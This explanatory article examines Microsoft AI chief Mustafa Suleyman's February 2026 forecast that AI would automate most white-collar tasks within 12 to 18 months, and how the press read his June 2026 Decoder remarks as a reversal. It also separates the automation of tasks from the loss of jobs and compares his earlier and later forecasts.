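# Mustafa Suleyman's February 2026 forecast of white-collar automation and his June 2026 revision

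## Who is Mustafa Suleyman, and what had he said about AI and work before 2026?

Mustafa Suleyman is the chief executive of Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own artificial intelligence models. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most tasks done by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers within 12 to 18 months. In June, on The Verge's podcast Decoder, he said he had meant tasks, not jobs, and the press reported this as a reversal. His opinion is worth considering because he directs the development of such models, but it needs checking because Microsoft sells AI to the offices he was talking about.

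### From DeepMind to Microsoft

Before working in AI, Suleyman dropped out of Oxford University to help start the Muslim Youth Helpline, a telephone counselling service, and then worked on human rights policy with the Mayor of London, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023. In 2010 he founded the AI company DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. They wanted to replicate human intelligence in software, a goal that Suleyman and Bhaskar's 2023 book, *The Coming Wave*, recalls as "crazy" for its time. Google's parent company bought DeepMind for £400 million in 2014, according to *DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman warns AI is a ‘fundamentally labor replacing’ tool* (Daniel, 2024). Suleyman ran DeepMind's applied work, took a policy post at Google in 2019, and left in 2022 to found Inflection AI with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman.

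Inflection made a chatbot called Pi, which Suleyman hoped would become something between a supportive friend and an executive assistant. He told 80,000 Hours that Inflection was "not an AGI company" and was not trying to build a superintelligence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine with the whole range of human mental abilities.

Microsoft hired him in March 2024. Its chief executive, Nadella, told staff that Suleyman would head a new organisation, Microsoft AI, for the company's consumer products and research (Nadella, 2024, *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*). He took charge of the teams behind the AI assistant Copilot, the search engine Bing and the browser Edge. Most of Inflection's staff came with him (Bass, 2024, *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind’s co-founder*).

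### The contract with OpenAI

This was a job in products, and Microsoft could not then have offered him much else. Microsoft built on large models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and had accepted limits on what it could develop itself. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that Microsoft could not pursue its own AGI research or train any model above a set amount of computation.

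Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new contract on 28 October 2025. Under the published terms (OpenAI, 2025), Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with other partners. It keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and holds about 27 percent of OpenAI's for-profit company, a stake then worth about $135 billion. The contract kept one restriction, which applied if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before OpenAI had declared that AGI existed. In that case, Microsoft's models had to stay under a computing limit well above what leading models then required.

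Nine days later, in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, which he would lead. He told Axios, in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, that the team would need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models, meaning models as good as the best in the world. By that estimate, his team did not yet have such a model when he made his forecast about office work in February 2026.

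His post narrowed again between the forecast and the June interview. Nadella and Suleyman, in *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, told staff on 17 March 2026 that Jacob Andreou, until then a vice president at Microsoft AI, would take over Copilot and that Suleyman would put all his energy into models. Reuters' *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (2026) linked the change to a rush to improve the assistant and get more people to use it. In his memo, Suleyman promised models tuned for business customers and lower costs for running AI across the company. He also wrote that he had come to Microsoft "with an overriding mission: to create Superintelligence". That is hard to reconcile with the consumer post that Nadella had announced in 2024, or with a contract that ruled out AGI research. He may have held the ambition privately all along. Still, he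 was describing his earlier position in the light of his current one, and the argument over his forecast is about whether he did so again.

The October contract also required OpenAI to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until OpenAI declared AGI and an independent panel of experts confirmed it. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced an amendment under which the payments are capped in total and run through 2030, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models became non-exclusive at the same time. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) reads the new wording as the end of the AGI clause. The clause was therefore in force when Suleyman spoke in February but not when he spoke in June. Nothing he said could have triggered it, since only OpenAI could make the declaration.

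### Tasks and jobs in a lawyer's week

White-collar work is office and professional work that people do mainly at a computer. A task is one unit of that work, such as drafting a contract clause. A job, or role, is the set of tasks and responsibilities that an employer pays one person to handle.

An imaginary commercial lawyer works 45 hours a week. She spends 12 hours drafting contracts, 10 checking documents for problems, 6 on legal research, 9 with clients, 5 negotiating with the other side and 3 on bills and administration. Automation means a machine does a task that a person used to do. If software checks the documents and reports the problems without her, it has automated 10 hours of her week. Augmentation means a machine helps with a task but the person still does part of it. If the software writes a first draft of each contract and she corrects it, her 12 hours of drafting might shrink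 to 5.

She now has 28 hours of work a week instead of 45, and she may fill the other 17 with new clients. But a firm with eight such lawyers has only 224 hours of work a week, which five of them could do. If the firm finds no new clients, three lawyers could lose their jobs even though no machine can do all of any lawyer's work.

In an interview with Marina Mogilko, host of the podcast Silicon Valley Girl, Suleyman imagines a lawyer who joins a group chat to give advice and brings along an AI paralegal to check facts and write summaries. The Singju Post published the transcript as *The Next 10 Years Will Change Humanity Forever* (2025). The AI would augment the lawyer's work but automate the checking and summarising that a human paralegal used to do. Suleyman also imagines a patient who talks to an AI doctor for half an hour and then sees the human one "for a shorter time".

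### AGI and superintelligence

Suleyman's definition of AGI has become less demanding each time it has changed. Suleyman and Bhaskar define it in their book's glossary as the point at which an AI can perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. They call an earlier stage "artificial capable intelligence", when systems can achieve many complex tasks but are far from fully general. In his November 2025 essay, Suleyman gives what he takes to be the common view, that AGI matches human performance at all tasks. By June 2026, he was using the term to mean an AI as good as most people at most things.

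A machine could pass the last of these tests and fail the first by a wide margin. Comparing a date for AGI that Suleyman gave in 2026 with one he gave in 2023 therefore cannot show that he now expects progress sooner.

In the November essay, Suleyman used "superintelligence" to mean AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks and probably keeps improving, because it has learned how to learn. By June 2026 he used the word for AI that far exceeds people at many tasks and discovers new knowledge by itself. He told Mogilko, in the interview transcribed by The Singju Post, that AGI was perhaps a step before superintelligence, but that people use the two terms more or less interchangeably.

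### What he said about work, 2023 to 2025

Suleyman wrote *The Coming Wave* (2023) with Michael Bhaskar, a writer and publisher. Its nearest forecast was that AI would match people at "a very wide range of tasks" within three years, or by 2026.

The book introduces the subject of jobs with a talk that Suleyman gave to about a dozen technology founders and executives a few years after DeepMind began. He reminded them that machines had displaced workers in the past, first by making specific tasks more efficient, then by making entire roles redundant, and soon whole sectors needed far fewer workers. He argued that AI would replace "intellectual manual labor" in much the same way over the next few decades. His audience was unconvinced, asking why economic statistics showed no sign of it and saying that AI would make people more productive and create new demand, and with it new jobs. Suleyman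 had already asked what would happen if AI could do most of the new jobs too.

In 2023 Suleyman presented the automation of tasks as the first stage in the loss of jobs, so his claims about the two are hard to separate.

Suleyman was also cautious at that time about predicting dates. He had proposed a "Modern Turing Test", in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million by running an online business. In the 80,000 Hours interview he said an AI might plausibly pass within two years with minor human oversight, since a person would still have to register the company and manage its bank account. But when Wiblin pressed him on the risk of AI running out of control, which Suleyman had put about ten years away, he said that people in the field were "really bad" at making such estimates. He said he could think only in blocks of time, such as short, medium and very far out (20 years or more),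 which are much less precise than the 12 to 18 months in his February 2026 forecast.

In January 2024, while still at Inflection, Suleyman attended the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, where a CNBC presenter asked him whether AI would replace humans in the workplace "in massive amounts", as Gizmodo recorded the question. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Mustafa Suleyman warns that AI is a 'fundamentally labor-replacing' tool* (2024) quotes his answer most fully. He said that in the long term, "over many decades", people would have to think hard about how to integrate these tools, because they were "fundamentally labor-replacing" if left completely to the market. For the next couple of decades, he said, they would augment people and make them more productive. He called what came after that "an open question".

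He spoke here of labour in general, not of tasks or jobs, and he attached a condition and a timescale of decades. The headline used his striking phrase but left out the timescale. He was also less enthusiastic about the near future than the headline suggests. Daniel reports him saying in the same interview that AI had perhaps reached "peak hype".

On a Davos panel that week, he sounded more urgent. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he was "pretty sure" that within five years AI would be able to act like an entrepreneur or a "mini project manager", inventing a product, getting it made and selling it at a profit. He said such systems would be cheap and widely available, and would completely change the economy. The two statements are in tension. If cheap software can do a project manager's work by 2029, it is not obvious why it would only augment project managers until the 2040s,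 unless employers are slow to adopt it or governments step in.

The Mogilko interview, dated 14 November 2025, went further on both tasks and employment. In The Singju Post's transcript, Suleyman calls human-level performance at most tasks "quite likely in the next five years" (by late 2030), though he would not say all knowledge tasks. He said models already did many tasks better than a person, including summarising, translating and transcribing. He then turned to roles, saying the models were taking steps towards being as good as a human project manager, marketing person or HR person.

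Later in the conversation he said that "these are labor replacing technologies", this time without the condition about the market. He accepted that the timelines were debatable, but he expected "significant structural disemployment" by 2050, by which he seems to have meant a lasting loss of work. He thought a large part of the population would struggle to compete with AI in the workplace. Governments would have to choose between a shorter working week and higher taxes on capital or some high incomes, with the proceeds going to everyone else. Redistribution on that scale suggests that he was talking about people without enough work, or any at all, and not just about automated tasks.

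In his essay eight days earlier, Suleyman had promised an AI that would "support and grow human roles, not take them away". That aim was consistent with his forecast to Mogilko only if he expected to fall short of it or expected other companies' AI to take roles away.

Through the end of 2025, he had predicted that job losses were decades away, and his forecasts for the next five years covered only what AI could do. In February 2026, three months after the Mogilko interview, he shortened his timeline for AI to be capable of most tasks from five years to 12 to 18 months, at least for office work. He included project managers and marketers as examples both times.

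## What exactly did he predict in February 2026?

Suleyman made his forecast in a 21-minute video interview with Roula Khalaf, the editor of the Financial Times. Futurism dates its publication to Wednesday 11 February 2026, and the newspaper promoted it on X the next day. Besides office work, he and Khalaf discussed medicine, China, AI researchers' pay and whether AI models could be conscious, according to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026). The newspaper's written article, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Mustafa Suleyman plots AI ‘self-sufficiency’ as Microsoft loosens OpenAI ties*, opened with Microsoft's plan to rely less on OpenAI.

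### The wording

Suleyman predicted that AI would reach "human-level performance" on "most, if not all, professional tasks", as quoted in *Microsoft AI CEO* by The Decoder, a news site unrelated to The Verge's podcast. He gave lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people as examples of "white-collar work, where you're sitting down at a computer", and said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months. Sarah O'Connor, a Financial Times columnist, quotes the same sentence in The Straits Times' *A meeting a day keeps the robots away* (2026) and calls the prediction "profoundly incorrect yet also quite useful".

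Read literally, this forecast is about tasks. Suleyman did not say in it how many lawyers or accountants would lose their jobs. But he described the work by naming whole occupations, and it is unclear how much of each he meant to include. "Sitting down at a computer" could loosely describe everything a lawyer does, or it could limit the forecast to work done at a screen, which would exclude court hearings.

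"Most" could refer to the number of tasks or to the hours they take, but the distinction matters little for the imaginary lawyer with a 45-hour week. Drafting, checking documents, research and administration are four of her six tasks and fill 31 of her hours. If AI took over all four, she would have 14 hours of work left, all of it with clients or in negotiations. So the forecast is very large even if it covers only tasks.

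"Fully automated" is the most demanding part of the forecast. A first draft that a lawyer has to correct would not count. For work to be fully automated, employers must also have adopted the AI that can do it. By 2027 a model might be able to prepare a company's accounts as well as an accountant and still prepare very few, because firms had not bought it, changed their procedures or decided who was responsible for its mistakes. Suleyman joined his two sentences with "so", as if automation followed directly from ability.

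Twelve months from the interview is February 2027 and 18 months is August 2027, both still in the future as of December 2026. He introduced his claim about ability with "I think", but didn't hedge his claim about automation that way.

### "Professional-grade AGI"

Suleyman called the AI he had in mind "professional-grade AGI". Stellar Moments describes this as a system that can do most of a regular professional's daily tasks, while TechSpot says it can do almost everything a professional does. The difference may come from Suleyman himself, who said "most, if not all" when talking about performance and "most" when talking about automation.

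This was a lower standard than matching people at all tasks, the standard in Suleyman's November 2025 essay. An AI accountant does not need to compose music or design a bridge.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Moves Toward AI Self-Sufficiency Amid Evolving OpenAI Ties* describes the goal more modestly, as automating "routine knowledge work" in legal, financial, marketing and administrative departments. Michael Davis, a research fellow in law at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), also thought Suleyman had fairly ordinary tasks in mind, such as writing documents, filling in spreadsheets and looking things up (UTS, 2026). If Suleyman meant only routine tasks, the forecast is much easier to believe, but then he was wrong to say "most, if not all, professional tasks".

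He also made a bigger prediction, that teams of these systems, which he called "organisational AGI", would work together to run a company or another large institution. According to TechFinitive's *Microsoft’s head of AI says office workers will be obsolete by 2026*, he said this was "coming into view in the next two or three years' time", which means between early 2028 and early 2029. "Coming into view" is vague enough to cover anything from a first experiment to a working insurance company with no managers. He added that the systems would make decisions but would "seek input from humans".

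This second forecast makes it harder to read the interview as only about tasks. Running an institution includes deciding what work needs doing and who should do it. If AI could make those decisions, many managers' whole jobs would be in doubt, not just their routine tasks.

### His reasons

Suleyman's first argument was about compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman Issues 18-Month Warning for Office Workers*, he said compute had grown by a factor of one trillion in 15 years and would grow another 1,000-fold within three years.

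These figures imply that growth will speed up. A trillion-fold increase over 15 years averages about 6.3-fold a year, while a 1,000-fold increase over three years averages tenfold a year. At the faster rate, developers in August 2027 would be training models with about 32 times as much compute as in February 2026, which is a good reason to expect better models. But predicting when models could automate accountants' work also requires knowing how much more of that work a model can do each time compute grows tenfold. In Stellar Moments' summary, Suleyman calls the relationship between compute and capability "pretty linear", but that does not specify the size of the gain.

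His second argument was that the change had already happened in software engineering. He said engineers were using "AI-assisted coding for the vast majority of their code production", and that this shift had happened in the previous six months. IBTimes UK quotes him as saying that current models coded "better than the vast majority of human coders, maybe even all of them".

This is better evidence than the compute figures because it concerns real workers and shows how quickly they can change their habits. But it shows AI taking over one task while the rest of the job remains. Suleyman says the engineers still debug the code, design the overall system and deploy the software. Nicole Kobie points out in TechFinitive that these are major parts of the job, so his example suggests that AI will do some professional work and leave the rest to people. Programmers can also run code to see whether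 it works, but there is no equally quick way to check a contract.

He similarly predicted that an AI would read a patient's whole record and make the diagnosis, while doctors would concentrate on care. Davis, writing for UTS, objects that caring for patients is a doctor's most fundamental professional task. If so, AI could become excellent at diagnosis without coming close to doing "most, if not all" of what doctors do.

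Both examples support Suleyman's explanation in June that he had been talking about tasks. *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) reported that explanation as a change of position. In February he was already describing engineers and doctors who kept their jobs after AI had taken over a central part of their work, but he did not say what would be left for the lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers in his forecast.

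### Objections at the time

Kobie suspected that Suleyman knew a lot about AI and less about other people's work. AI might handle legal paperwork, she wrote, but it would not appear in court or negotiate a big merger. Project managers move data around, but they also talk to people to find out what is delaying them. This objection is strong against a forecast about whole jobs but weaker against one about "most" tasks, which leaves room for court hearings and difficult conversations.

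*Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026), published in Fortune, compared the prediction with what AI had done in offices so far. A 2025 Thomson Reuters report had found that lawyers, accountants and auditors were trying AI on narrow tasks such as document review, with marginal productivity gains. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had found that software developers took 20 percent longer on their tasks when they used AI. METR's result has little bearing on Suleyman's forecast because the developers used tools from early 2025, before the shift in programming that he described. The Thomson Reuters report is a bigger problem for the forecast, because it suggests that law and accounting firms were still experimenting, and he gave them at most 18 months to hand over most of their work.

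Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the forecast. TechSpot reported that the company expected professional-grade AGI to win it a large share of the business market. IBTimes UK noted that the people making the boldest predictions about office work were also selling the tools to automate it. It said the 18-month figure felt "less like a forecast and more like a product roadmap", but accepted that this did not make the prediction wrong.

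Microsoft's interest is more mixed, however, because it also sells office software by subscription, often at a price per user, so a customer that employs fewer people may buy less of it. Estrada (2026) reports that Microsoft's share price fell 34 percent between 28 October 2025 and 27 March 2026, as AI coding agents weighed on software companies' valuations. Suleyman therefore had a commercial reason to say that AI would soon do office tasks, but much less reason to say that it would eliminate office jobs.

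In the interview, the Financial Times also asked him about his 2023 prediction that "hallucinations", the false statements that AI models produce, would be largely gone by 2025. He stood by it and said they had been "largely eliminated", though he accepted that there were still errors. Kobie doubted that most users would agree. If Suleyman judges the February forecast as generously, he may well consider it correct in August 2027 regardless of how much of accountants' work has been automated.

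According to Stellar Moments, he also told Khalaf that AI would pass his $100,000 business test during 2026, about a year later than the date he had called plausible in 2023.

### From tasks to jobs

Investors and office workers were already nervous when the interview appeared. The week before, software shares had fallen sharply after Anthropic and OpenAI announced AI agents for businesses. AI agents use software tools to carry out a series of steps toward a goal, and investors feared that companies would use them instead of the software they rent. Analysts called the fall the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service", the industry's name for renting out software. In the week of the interview, an essay by the AI researcher Matt Shumer went viral. Angelo reports that Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic reached America, and said this would be more dramatic.

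Readers had also heard a similar warning in 2025, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. TechSpot treated Suleyman's forecast as the same prediction with a shorter deadline. But Amodei was talking only about entry-level jobs, and the comparison made Suleyman's forecast about tasks read as a forecast about jobs.

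Other outlets made similar changes. Business Insider's headline, reproduced by Currier (2026) in *Microsoft AI CEO predicts 'most, if not all' white-collar tasks*, stayed fairly close to what he had said. TweakTown's *Microsoft's AI boss says AI could replace all white-collar jobs* departed further from it, as did the headline of Ziyauddin's (2026) *Meet Mustafa Suleyman* on the Indian news site NewsX. The table compares the versions.

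| Where | What AI would automate or replace | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, post on X | Most tasks of accountants, lawyers and other professionals | 12 to 18 months |
| Business Insider headline, in Currier | "Most, if not all" white-collar tasks | Within 18 months |
| The Decoder, headline | "Most" white-collar tasks | 18 months |
| Fortune headline, Angelo | All white-collar work | 18 months |
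| TechSpot, opening | Most white-collar jobs | 12 to 18 months |
| TweakTown, headline | All white-collar jobs | Within 18 months |
| NewsX headline, Ziyauddin | Most white-collar jobs | 12 months |
| TechFinitive, headline | Office workers, who would be "obsolete" | By 2026 |

Even Business Insider's version was stronger than the original. Suleyman had said that AI would perform "most, if not all" tasks at a human level, but the headline said that AI would automate "most, if not all" tasks. The Decoder used "tasks" in its headline, but its first sentence announced the end of traditional white-collar work.

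Several outlets quoted Suleyman just below their own looser paraphrase. TechRadar, for example, wrote that AI would be able to replace job roles, then quoted his full sentence about tasks. Suleyman had made it easier to confuse tasks with jobs by talking about "being" a lawyer or an accountant, but his sentence did not justify "all" or a deadline in 2026.

The Decoder also contrasted Suleyman with his boss, Nadella. It reported that Nadella expected AI to automate existing mental tasks while new, more demanding ones emerged. Suleyman's sentence is compatible with that, since he said nothing about new tasks, but the headlines make the two men seem further apart.

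### The forecast comes round again in May

Fortune reissued its article on 16 May 2026 under the same headline, including the 18-month timeline for white-collar work. Angelo now wrote that Suleyman's interview had taken place "earlier this year" and noted at the end that a version of the article had appeared in February. Angelo also wrote that the three months since had not "aged his take well", because evidence was mounting that AI was "kind of a bust". A reader counting 18 months from the new date would arrive at November 2027, three months after Suleyman's actual deadline.

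The article ranked first among the most popular stories on Fortune's *Microsoft* page, and the Irish Examiner also ran the text as *Microsoft AI chief says white-collar work will be automated by 18 months*. On 22 May, Davis remarked that the prediction was "getting another run" in the business and technology press "for some reason". He summarised it as giving people 12 to 18 months before AI completely absorbed their jobs. This version was circulating a few weeks before Suleyman spoke to The Verge.

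## Did he take the prediction back in June 2026?

Suleyman did not withdraw his February forecast when he appeared on Decoder on 8 June 2026, but he denied that it had been about jobs. The host, Nilay Patel, asked him twice whether the timeline still held, and Suleyman gave no clear answer either time. In December he offered slightly later dates for a forecast that was not quite the same.

### The exchange on Decoder

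Patel, who has a background in law, had challenged Suleyman about the legal profession well before they discussed jobs. In the full transcript, Decoder's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, he argued that progress in programming is a poor guide to progress elsewhere. He said a judge does not check legal writing the way a computer checks code, and a bad enough mistake can put its author in jail. Suleyman was not sure the difference was so great. He said programming involves judgement too, because code can run perfectly and still not be the app the customer wanted. He added that AI had reached roughly human level in conversation, which has no automatic test either.

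Patel asked how he measured that. Suleyman described his AI assistant's daily briefing, which draws on his emails, Teams conversations and documents and lists what he should do next. He called it "basically better than what my chief of staff can produce".

This illustrates the distinction he was about to draw, since AI had outdone his chief of staff at one task but the job apparently still existed. But writing such a briefing requires deciding what matters and recommending what to do about it, and Suleyman credited the AI with that kind of analysis.

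The forecast came up after Suleyman had talked about Microsoft's work in healthcare. Patel said Suleyman had taken a "vastly more aggressive approach" four months earlier, and read out his sentence about lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people. Patel took this to mean that a year from then these people "will not have jobs", and asked, "Is that still your timeline?"

"No, no, no. Hold on a sec," Suleyman replied. What he said next shows that he was rejecting Patel's inference, not answering the question about the timeline. He pointed out that he had said "tasks", and "that does not mean jobs". He said labour economists have a taxonomy of the parts that make up a role, and gave as examples sending an email, talking to a colleague and putting together a PowerPoint presentation. Such sub-tasks would "increasingly become digitized, automated", he said, but that did not necessarily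 mean the role would go away.

He expected people to spend less time on "narrow administrative menial tasks" and more on creative work and judgement, which he said would create much more value. They could also test more ideas in parallel, because each would cost less to carry out. But he also said that earlier labour-saving technology had left people busier, easier to reach and more stressed, which he called the "revenge effects of efficiency".

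Suleyman then invited Patel to ask what work would look like in five, 10 or 15 years. Patel declined and returned to the wording of the February sentence. He said it did not distinguish between tasks and sub-tasks, but began with white-collar work and went on to name professions. By its wording, he said, the practice of law would look totally different within a year. He asked again whether Suleyman was "still on that timeline".

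Patel conflated two claims. He said the sentence meant that most lawyers would have their jobs fully automated, which does not follow, because automating most of a lawyer's tasks is not the same as automating most lawyers' jobs. He had much better grounds for saying that the practice of law would look totally different, since the imaginary lawyer might keep her job but would hardly ever draft or research anything. Suleyman could have agreed with that without giving up his distinction.

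Instead, he again explained the distinction between tasks and jobs. He said tasks are the work people do to get their overall job done, and automating them would free people for the parts that need more judgement. He joked that this was "maybe too nuanced even for the Financial Times", but the newspaper had itself written about tasks when it promoted the interview on X.

Suleyman then conceded, without Patel asking, that AI would automate "more and more of this work, tasks, jobs, roles, activity", whether it took a few years, a decade or 20 years. "We can quibble over the timelines", he said. He had just insisted that tasks are not jobs, but he now said that AI would take over both. He said the longer term would be challenging, and that what mattered was who owned these systems, who they answered to and what rules slowed them down. He wanted to avoid "ridiculous amounts of instability" during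 the transition.

Patel finally suggested that political pressure had softened the whole industry's language, including Suleyman's. Suleyman asked himself whether his beliefs had changed in the last six months and said, "The answer is no." As evidence he mentioned *The Coming Wave*, which he said had warned three years earlier about surveillance, concentrated wealth and power, and threats to democracy. He did not include jobs in that list. The book shows that he had worried about automation for a long time, but it fits poorly with a firm distinction between tasks and jobs, because in a talk he recounts there, machines first make particular tasks more efficient and then make entire roles redundant.

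### How the press reported it

The Verge, which produces Decoder, also ran a news story on the interview, *Microsoft AI chief walks back comments about AI taking over white-collar work* (Roth, 2026). Roth wrote that Suleyman was walking back a statement about AI automating white-collar workers' jobs, but the statement she quoted is about their tasks. She summarised his new position as AI helping people to complete tasks "rather than do their jobs".

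That summary is milder than what Suleyman had told Patel. It describes software that helps someone complete a task, which augments their work, whereas he had said AI would automate sub-tasks. Roth overstated his February claim and understated his June one, so he seemed to have changed his position more than he had.

Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers* has a worse version of the same problem. It says Suleyman claimed in February that AI would replace office workers within 12 to 18 months, "took back" those statements in June, and now describes AI as more of a helpmate. French and Italian outlets followed. The full headline of Clubic's *Le patron de l'IA chez Microsoft ne croit plus que l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) says he no longer thinks AI will steal readers' jobs, and Punto Informatico's *Suleyman di Microsoft ritratta* uses a verb meaning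 "retracts". Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Are No Longer Predicting A 'Jobs Apocalypse'*, listed him as the latest AI leader to "course-correct".

Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* contains both interpretations. Below that headline, the article describes Suleyman as having "cleared up the intent" of his remark, which people had "apparently misconstrued". It also includes the longer February quotation, which uses the word "tasks" twice.

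Most of these accounts of a reversal depend on a mistake headline writers made in February, when they treated Suleyman's prediction about tasks as one about jobs. Anyone who believed he had predicted the end of office jobs would naturally hear "I said tasks" as a climbdown. By May the mistake had reached the OECD's online monitor of AI incidents and hazards, in an entry dated 16 May and titled *Microsoft AI Chief Warns of Imminent Automation of White-Collar Jobs* (2026). The entry's AI-generated summary first mentions human-level performance at most office tasks, then in the next sentence refers to the automation of "roles" and the risk of job displacement.

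Decoder's title went too far in the opposite direction. Suleyman never said that superintelligence "won't take your job". He said that automating tasks did not necessarily eliminate a role, and a few minutes later that AI would automate roles too, at some point in the next few years or decades.

### February and June compared

The table sets his statements on Decoder beside the February forecast.

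| | February 2026 | June 2026 | Was it in the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI would automate | Professional tasks | Tasks; in the longer term, jobs and roles as well | Tasks, yes; jobs and roles, no |
| How much | "Most", and "fully" | "More and more" | No |
| By when | Within 12 to 18 months | No date for office tasks; a few years to 20 years for the wider change | No; he left the old deadline unanswered |
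| Effect on employment | Not stated for the four occupations | Roles need not disappear; people do more creative work and judgement | No |

The record supports him on the word "tasks", but the kind of task he described changed. In February he talked about "most, if not all, professional tasks". In June he talked about work that was rote, manual and menial. The imaginary lawyer spends three hours a week on bills and administration. Even if all 10 hours of checking documents count as rote, the total is 13 hours, less than half of the 31 that the February forecast could cover.

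But his own examples don't fit the narrower description. His chief of staff's briefing is not menial work, and neither is a conversation with a colleague. It is hard to see how an AI could automate that conversation without replacing the colleague. When Patel pressed him, Suleyman also went back to saying "most of the tasks". He may have chosen the humblest examples to reassure people, without having decided that the harder tasks were safe from automation.

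Dropping "fully" and "most" matters more for anyone who wants to check the forecast. If AI did 5 percent of office work this year and 6 percent the next, it would be doing "more and more" of it. The February forecast could turn out to be wrong, but it is hard to imagine what would make the June version wrong, short of a collapse of the industry.

Suleyman gave the range of a few years to 20 years when he turned to the longer term, and he applied it to automating everything people do at work, jobs included. It did not replace his February deadline of 12 to 18 months. By 8 June, almost four months had passed, leaving between eight and 14. He did not say whether AI was on course to meet it.

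In the same episode, Suleyman gave timelines for other AI developments but did not mention his February deadline for office tasks, which was the one he had to defend. He said that superintelligence was "just around the corner" and that the singularity, a point at which AI improves itself without limit, was decades away. He also thought existing methods would take AI "a very long way in the next three years", though he was unsure that they would be enough for full superintelligence.

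Suleyman had not previously given this account of what would happen to workers when discussing the forecast. His general reassurance to lawyers and accountants in June left out "organisational AGI", the teams of AI systems running whole institutions that he had also predicted in February, and Patel did not ask about it. If such systems worked, they would make many of the decisions that Suleyman was now reserving for people with spare time.

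### Clarification or retreat

The wording of the quotation suggests that he was only clarifying, and so does his reasoning, which had not changed. He gave Patel the same figures for the growth of computing power as in February and again concluded that more computing power would probably bring AI level with people on "many, many more tasks". It would be odd for him to keep making the argument for the forecast if he had lost faith in it.

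The view he expressed in June also fits what he had told CNBC in 2024 and Marina Mogilko in a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post. Twenty years from June 2026 is 2046, close to the 2050 he had given Mogilko for a lasting loss of work. He had already distinguished tasks from jobs in the two earlier interviews, and in all three he expected AI to master tasks fairly soon and large numbers of people to lose work a good deal later. He was vague about how much later, and in June he allowed that it might be only a few years.

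The evidence that he retreated is mostly in how he handled Patel's questions. If he still believed the forecast, he could simply have said that he expected tasks to be automated, but not jobs. That would have corrected Patel and defended the prediction.

He may have had an innocent reason for not confirming the date. Patel's first question tied the timeline to the claim that lawyers would have no jobs in a year, and a "yes" would have made a damaging headline whatever he said next. This explains his response to the second question less well, because Patel was then asking whether being a lawyer would look totally different, which is a fair reading of "most of those tasks will be fully automated". Suleyman had already explained that he did not mean jobs, so he could have confirmed the date with little risk of confusion.

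Suleyman also denied that his beliefs had changed, saying that nothing had changed in six months, a period that included the February interview. If that was true, he still believed in June that AI would fully automate most tasks in law, accounting, project management and marketing by August 2027. That belief would be inconsistent with treating the timeline as something to "quibble" over, unless that remark applied only to the longer term.

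What Suleyman said about jobs in June is better described as a clarification than a retraction. He had never predicted that most lawyers would be out of work by 2027, and the outlets that reported a retraction were wrong about what he said in February. He is partly to blame for the confusion, because he had listed occupations when describing the work to be automated.

He retreated publicly on the tasks themselves. He stopped using the strong words, chose more modest examples and would not repeat the deadline. The interview does not show whether he had also become less confident in private, but his statements six months later suggest that his confidence in what AI would be able to do had not fallen much.

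### What he said in December

On 7 December 2026, Suleyman spoke to Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, at the magazine's Brainstorm AI conference in San Francisco. He said that models would "exceed human-level performance on many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks". He thought this was likely in 2027 and certain by 2028. *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) called this "a slightly roomier forecast" than the one in February.

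That is right about the dates. The window he gave in February ran from February to August 2027, and "likely in '27" covers all of it and four more months. How much further the outer limit moved depends on what he meant by "by '28". He added less than five months to the old deadline if he meant the start of 2028, and more than 16 if he meant the end of that year.

Lichtenberg compares Suleyman's December statement with his February claim about automation, but the December statement is about ability. Suleyman made both claims in February and, as Lichtenberg quotes him, renewed only the one about ability in December. If companies are slow to hand work over to capable models, the December forecast could prove correct and the February automation forecast wrong.

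The June forecast is narrower than the February claim about ability. "Most, if not all" became "many, if not most", and "professional tasks" became "digital knowledge work tasks", which leaves out work done in courtrooms and hospital wards. The new forecast is bolder in one respect, because Suleyman now predicts that AI will exceed human performance, not just equal it.

That higher standard may be less demanding than it looks, because Suleyman uses the phrase "human-level performance" loosely. On Decoder, he partly based his claim about conversation on the millions of people who use chatbots for advice and emotional support, which he called "a pretty robust measure". Patel told him he disagreed with almost all of it. The number of users measures popularity, and people may use a chatbot because it is free and always available, even if a good counsellor would do better. Unless Suleyman names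 the tasks and the people he is comparing AI with, he and his critics could look at the same models in 2028 and disagree about whether he was right.

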